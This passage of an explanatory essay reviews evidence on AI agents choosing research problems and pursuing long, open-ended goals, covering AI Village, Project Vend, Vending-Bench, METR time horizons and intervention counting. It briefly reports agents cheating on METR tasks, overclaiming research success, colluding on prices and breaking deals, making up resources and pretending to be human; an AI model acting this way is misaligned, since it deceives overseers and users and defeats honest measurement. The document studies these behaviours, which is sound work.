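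Novelty is easier to check than importance, but automated checks have their own problems. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 40 questions from newly accepted papers. When asked to judge, the model correctly classed 98% as unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers stated this plainly. Building the answers from the model's judgement and separate checks of the cited papers raised that share to 95%. No similar fix exists for judging importance, and a question can be unstudied because it is trivial.

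The number of citations a paper receives can stand in for its importance. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses citations to train one model to judge ideas and another to propose them. The judge also worked on papers from later years and from fields it hadn't trained on, so this kind of taste seems learnable. But fashionable topics also attract citations, so a system trained on citation counts may avoid work that is unpopular at first, as Shechtman's was.

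Bisht and colleagues argue that AI is already biasing the choice of problems in this way. They call this the McNamara fallacy, which means measuring what is easy to measure and treating everything else as unimportant. For example, a system searching for better solid battery materials can optimise how well a material conducts ions, but people have to decide whether conductivity, stability or ease of manufacture is the real obstacle. They cite a study of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6%.

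That study is about people who use AI tools, so it doesn't show what an agent would choose alone. Their own experiment is more relevant, because they asked 12 models to propose new hypotheses after reading 102 papers in materials science and biology. For the materials papers, taking ten hypotheses from ten models instead of one model raised the effective number of different ideas only from 2.9 to 3.6. We would need the same figure for ten human experts to know how low this is, but it suggests that asking several models is a poor substitute for asking people with different backgrounds.

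Bisht and colleagues exempt mathematics from their argument because a computer can check a proof within seconds. The exemption seems too broad when it comes to choosing problems, since Lean accepts a valid proof whether the theorem is deep or pointless. First Proof's organisers consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving things. But Abouzaid and colleagues wrote in June that they "do not have concrete proposals" for experiments that would measure whether AI can produce them.

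Some developers would rather leave the choice to people. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a system that does much of the research itself but has scientists select the hypotheses, because this takes "intentional, well-informed scientific judgement".

### A feasible blinded test

A test could still combine the best parts of these experiments. It might work like this:

1. The organisers choose a broad field and fix a date. Researchers and an AI system get the same literature and time, and each entrant submits one problem with a short case for it. Any ranking of the AI's drafts happens inside the harness, with no person choosing.
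2. An editor puts all the submissions into one style and mixes in problems drawn at random from published lists of open questions. If neither group beats these, its choices added little.
3. Experts who don't know the sources score novelty and importance separately, and predict which problems will lead somewhere.
4. The organisers randomly assign half of the problems to teams of people and agents, who also don't know the sources. Other experts then grade the results.
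5. The other half stay secret, with a published hash to fix their contents. After one, three and five years, the organisers check whether anyone has independently worked on them and what came of it.

Keeping half of them secret matters because publishing a problem can make it popular. The AI Scientist's grokking idea would count as a success in the secret half, and the organisers would also know how many ideas had failed. Bisht and colleagues propose a public register of AI-generated hypotheses, filed before any experiment starts, so that successes in ordinary research could also be compared with the total number of ideas.

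The human work would be expensive but manageable. In the Stanford study, the final overall scores differed by 0.56 points. If individual ideas' scores have a standard deviation of about 1.1 (an assumption), detecting that difference would take roughly 60 projects per group. If each project takes 103 hours, the Stanford average, and pays $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, comparing only human and AI ideas would cost about $320,000 before computing and reviewers. Agents could do more of the projects for less money, but they might be better at carrying out the kinds of ideas models propose, so human teams should take an equal share from each group.

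Such a test would cover choice within a field. The organisers could also let the system choose the field, but a judge might then have to compare a question about ant colonies with one about battery materials, and experts already disagree about which questions within a single field are worthwhile.

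## How well do AI systems pursue open-ended goals over long periods?

After choosing or being given a good problem, an agent may still have to work on it for days or weeks. Agents have done this impressively when a program could check their progress, as in the 88-hour Navier–Stokes run. Their record is weaker on goals that involve other people or have no clear end, but most public experiments with such goals used models that are now old.

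### What a long run demands

Suppose someone tells an agent to raise as much money for charity as it can in a month. The agent has to turn this into subgoals, such as picking a charity, opening a donation page and finding people who might give. It also has to remember what it has done. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness removes or condenses older messages, and an agent that kept poor notes may forget its donation page and open a second one. If the donation link in its emails is broken, nobody may tell it, so it has to notice that no money is coming in and fix the link instead of sending more emails. It also has to judge when more emails would only annoy people.

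Noticing and repairing mistakes matters more as a run gets longer. If each step has a 99% chance of succeeding and one bad step ruins the project, an agent completes 100 steps 37% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. If it catches and repairs nine mistakes in ten, only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage, and its chance of completing 1,000 steps rises to 37%.

### The AI Village

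Since April 2025, an organisation called AI Digest has been giving AI agents open-ended goals in a public experiment, the AI Village. The project's blog gives "raise money for charity" and "build an audience on Substack" as examples. The agents run on models from several companies. They have computers with internet access, share a group chat, and can send emails, build websites and post on social media. People choose the goals, the participating models and the running hours, which increased to four a day in October 2025.

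Visitors to the AI Village could at first talk to the agents in a chat. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that, with visitors' help, the agents raised about $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park. After AI Digest closed the chat to humans, the agents made $200 selling their own merchandise, recruited 39 people for an experiment they had designed, and gained 98 newsletter subscribers. AI Digest calls these later results almost fully autonomous, but adds that the audience and customers were often the Village's own viewers. Fans of the project are much more likely than strangers to buy a T-shirt from an AI agent, so the agents might have sold far less without the publicity.

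The two sets of results don't show how much the visitors helped, because the goals and the models had changed too. The agents from late 2025 were much better than the earlier ones. OpenAI's o3 regularly abandoned its assigned goal and worked on spreadsheets instead, and it made up resources such as a phone or a budget. AI Digest didn't see this in GPT-5.2.

Ordinary technical trouble could still use up most of a run. In November 2025, the agents' goal was to create a popular daily puzzle game. According to a progress summary on AI Digest, they spent most of the first 11 days on login problems and on bugs in getting the game online. They did send more than 120 marketing emails. (Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the summary, which warns that it may contain mistakes.)

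Better models haven't improved every result. Shoshannah Tekofsky's May 2026 post on AI Village was headlined "More capable AI, less money raised" and subtitled "It helps if your donors are human". The amount an agent raises depends on its donors as well as its skill, so it is a poor measure of skill.

### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had an AI agent run a real business. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was told to make a profit by stocking popular products. Willison's *Project Vend* lists its tools, including notes, web search, control over prices and a way to talk to customers on Slack, the office's chat service. Andon Labs staff did the physical work, such as restocking the shop, and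 acted as its wholesaler without Claudius knowing.

Claudius lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. For a while, it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. It also had trouble learning from its mistakes. After an employee questioned why it offered a staff discount when nearly all its customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

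In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius also got an AI boss, Seymour Cash, which set business goals and approved strategies. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, discounts fell by about 80%, giveaways fell by half, and the shop became profitable. But Cash approved requests to go easy on customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and the two agents sometimes chatted through the night about "eternal transcendence".

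The second phase shows that the agents could run the shop at a profit with a better set-up. But people had studied the losses and worked out what to change, so they were largely responsible for the project's most important recovery. They also changed the model, the tools and the management at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the model.

### Vending-Bench

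Andon Labs also built a simulated version of the business, where people can't help once a run has begun. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent manages a vending machine for a simulated year and has to deal with stock, prices, fees and dishonest suppliers. The headline score averages five runs per model, which reduces the effect of a single lucky run.

According to ccm-design-engineer's *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day, and goes bankrupt if it misses ten days' payments. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million output tokens. The agent can see only about 69,000 tokens at a time, roughly a thousandth of what it writes in a run, so it depends heavily on its notes and reminders.

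In a newer version, several agents compete. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran machines on a busy street and could email one another under pseudonyms. The agents began to coordinate their prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below a minimum price it had proposed. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

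That result is good evidence that a current agent can keep a simple business going for a simulated year with nobody correcting it, though it is probably well short of what is possible. Andon Labs once estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000 a year in the version without rivals, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because competitors take customers. Vending-Bench is also less open-ended than the Village. The agent can choose its own methods, but its goal is a bank balance and the year ends on a fixed date, so it never has to decide what counts as success or when to stop.

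| Experiment | What people set up | What people did during the run | What people changed between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village | Goals, computers, running hours | Talked to the agents while the chat was open; read, bought and donated | Models, goals, access to the chat |
| Project Vend | Instructions, tools, starting stock and money | Restocked, played the wholesaler, bargained as customers | Model, tools and management |
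| Vending-Bench 2 | The simulation, instructions and tools | Nothing | The model under test; the competitive version also added rivals |

None of these sources gives a full count of technical restarts. This is a serious gap in the records of the Village and the shop, because an agent that crashed five times and needed a person to restart it is very different from one that recovered by itself.

### What METR's time horizon measures

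The best-known measure of how long a task AI can handle comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR calculates it in three steps:

1. Skilled people do each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours.
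2. The model tries the same tasks in a harness. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* notes that the models had no time limit and a generous token limit in the original study, and failed only by submitting a wrong answer.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task, and reads off the length where the rate is 50%.

The curve has the form P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where P is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes humans, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a four-hour horizon and b = 1 would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

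By definition, a model with a four-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take people four hours, so it isn't reliable on tasks of that length. The horizon also doesn't measure how long the model can run. The model might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes or work on it all day.

Horizons have grown quickly, from two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and around 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which introduced the current, larger set of tasks, estimates that horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

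METR has nearly run out of hard tasks, however. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so a few results can change a high estimate substantially. In June 2026, METR couldn't give a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. The model cheated on tasks with clear scoring rules, and the same behaviour may be hard to spot when a person gives a model a vague, open-ended goal and reads only its final report.

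### Why a long horizon doesn't guarantee open-ended success

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a way to score the answer, which makes them good for comparing models. But they leave out much of what makes the charity project hard. The agent doesn't have to choose a goal, persuade strangers or decide when the work is good enough. Each task is also separate, so a mistake in one can't affect the next.

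OpenAI's results suggest that the difference is large. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports from a November follow-up that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

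With b = 1, a model with an 11.3-hour horizon should succeed on about 79% of three-hour tasks, far above 46%. The comparison is rough because the agents, tasks and scoring all differ, but it fits the idea that an hour of real research is harder for an agent than an hour of METR's tasks. The variation between kinds of work is also a good reason not to rely on one number for all of them.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested agents on something closer to a whole research project. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", describe an evaluation in which agents try to invent a new training method for AI models. The goal was to match SDPO, a method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Human researchers had recently published SDPO in a paper that the agents' models had never seen. The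 agents spent thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments, and their best attempt achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement.

This is probably the most direct evidence against the view that agents can already do machine-learning research from start to finish. But it involves only one human method, SDPO, which Epoch AI chose because it had worked. Most human projects produce nothing as good, so the 15% doesn't measure the gap between an agent and a typical researcher. Epoch AI could measure that gap by giving several researchers the same starting point and budget.

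### How long people let agents run

Experiments show what agents do when left alone, but most users don't leave them alone for long. Anthropic studied this using data from its coding agent, Claude Code, in a report that appears in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Its unit of analysis is the turn, which starts when a user sends a message and ends when Claude stops.

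| Measure | Earlier, or new users | Later, or experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the longest turns (99.9th percentile) | Under 25 minutes, October 2025 | Over 45 minutes, January 2026 |
| Sessions with automatic approval of all actions | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

The longest turns are rare, about one in 1,000. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. These figures are almost a year old, and the longest runs have since become much longer. Anthropic's enzyme search, for example, lasted 21 hours.

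Experienced users approve actions automatically more often than beginners do, and they also interrupt more often. A user who approves each action before it happens has little need to interrupt, while one who lets the agent run has to watch for trouble and step in. The experienced users' 9% interruption rate therefore doesn't mean that Claude was doing worse for them than for beginners.

Claude sometimes cut its own turns short to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Users often want it to ask, since a wrong guess at the start could waste the next hour.

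### Permitted and possible autonomy

The study measured how much agents do alone under the settings and habits people have chosen (permitted autonomy), not how much they could do alone if people let them (possible autonomy). At the time, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while the longest turns in the study lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warned against comparing these figures directly. In a passage quoted by Ftrain, it described METR's test as "an idealized setting with no human interaction and no real-world consequences" and noted that the five hours are human working time.

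The way the turns lengthened is better evidence of a gap between how much autonomy models can handle and how much people give them. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports a smooth increase across model releases. If new abilities had been the only cause, we would expect a jump with each new model. Anthropic concludes that the models could handle more autonomy than they were given. That seems right, though users may also have been learning to write better instructions or choosing longer jobs. People can also give a model too much autonomy. In the first phase of Project Vend, they gave Claudius more than it could use well.

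Google DeepMind's figure for its own programmers should be read with the same caution. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, found no significant speedup in AI research and development from start to finish, and humans remained involved even where AI had automated parts of it. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

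The 88% includes changes for which a programmer typed one clarifying sentence as well as changes for which the programmer wrote half the code, so it doesn't show that AI would have failed at all of them alone. Company rules or cautious managers could also keep the figure high, whatever the model can do. To find out how many changes needed a person, Google could rerun a random sample of the 88% without the human messages. If, hypothetically, 30% of the reruns produced acceptable code, AI could do about 38% of all the changes alone (12% plus 30% of 88%).

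Seven weeks later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, in an interview quoted in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This seems to differ from the earlier account, but in the article, the term means AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors. AI can help a lot with that while people still steer most of the changes, so we can learn little about autonomy from his statement.

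Anthropic has published a similar measure with a very different scale. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into categories. Claude then examined how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation. By August, Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, meaning it did most of the work from a high-level request while people supervised. None of the work was fully autonomous.

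The rise is striking and would be hard to explain by grading errors alone. The exact level is less certain, because one copy of a model graded work done by other copies. Outsiders also have trouble checking such figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined a related question, how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

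These numbers can't be used to rank the three companies because they measure different things. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks of a certain length, Google's 12% is a share of code changes, and Anthropic's 26% is a share of research work that still had human supervision. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* more usefully distinguishes between fixing a button reported as broken, finding out why a network is slow, and deciding what a team should build next. A company could have AI do nearly all of the first kind of work and none of the last, which requires choosing the problem.

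### Counting interventions

An intervention rate is the number of times people step in divided by the amount of work the agent does. It is more informative than the word "autonomous", but only if whoever reports it explains what counts as stepping in.

Suppose an agent runs an online floor tile shop for 40 hours. People send it four corrections, restart it twice after it gets stuck, and edit its standing instructions four times. The agent also needs approval before it buys stock, and people refuse three of its 30 requests.

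| What counts as an intervention | Total | Per hour | Average time between interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections only | 4 | 0.10 | 10 hours |
| Corrections and restarts | 6 | 0.15 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| The above and prompt edits | 10 | 0.25 | 4 hours |
| The above and refused purchases | 13 | 0.33 | About 3 hours |
| The above and approved purchases | 40 | 1.00 | 1 hour |

The owner's claim that the agent needed a correction every ten hours and a critic's claim that people were involved every hour would both be true. The refusals clearly changed what happened. Approvals are the hardest to classify. The 27 approvals added nothing if the owner clicked "yes" without reading, but they were a real safeguard if the owner checked each order carefully, and the prospect of a check may also have made the agent buy more carefully.

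A prompt edit should count for more than a one-off correction. A correction such as "don't order the blue tiles" affects one purchase, but a new instruction to "never sell below cost" affects every later sale. Much of the work people did on Project Vend between its two phases was of this kind, and counting only the messages sent during the second phase would miss all of it.

A comparison can also reverse depending on whether it counts interruptions per turn or per hour of work. Suppose new users interrupt 5% of turns that last one minute each, and experienced users interrupt 9% of turns that last three minutes each (the lengths are invented). Experienced users interrupt more often per turn, but new users interrupt more often per hour (3 times, compared with 1.8).

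Software can also intervene in an agent's work. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring system blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026, or over 20,000 actions. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people look at roughly 50 of them. Counting only human interventions would make the agents look almost unsupervised, even though people decided what the monitors should block. Anyone who reports an intervention rate should therefore list automatic interventions separately.

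A falling rate of human intervention is a good sign only if the agent still does the work. An agent that spends 40 hours retrying a failed login while nobody watches has an intervention rate of zero. Anthropic's study gives a convincing example because it reports both interventions and success. Between August and December 2025, human interventions per session among the company's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Without the success rate, the drop in interventions could have meant that staff had stopped paying attention.
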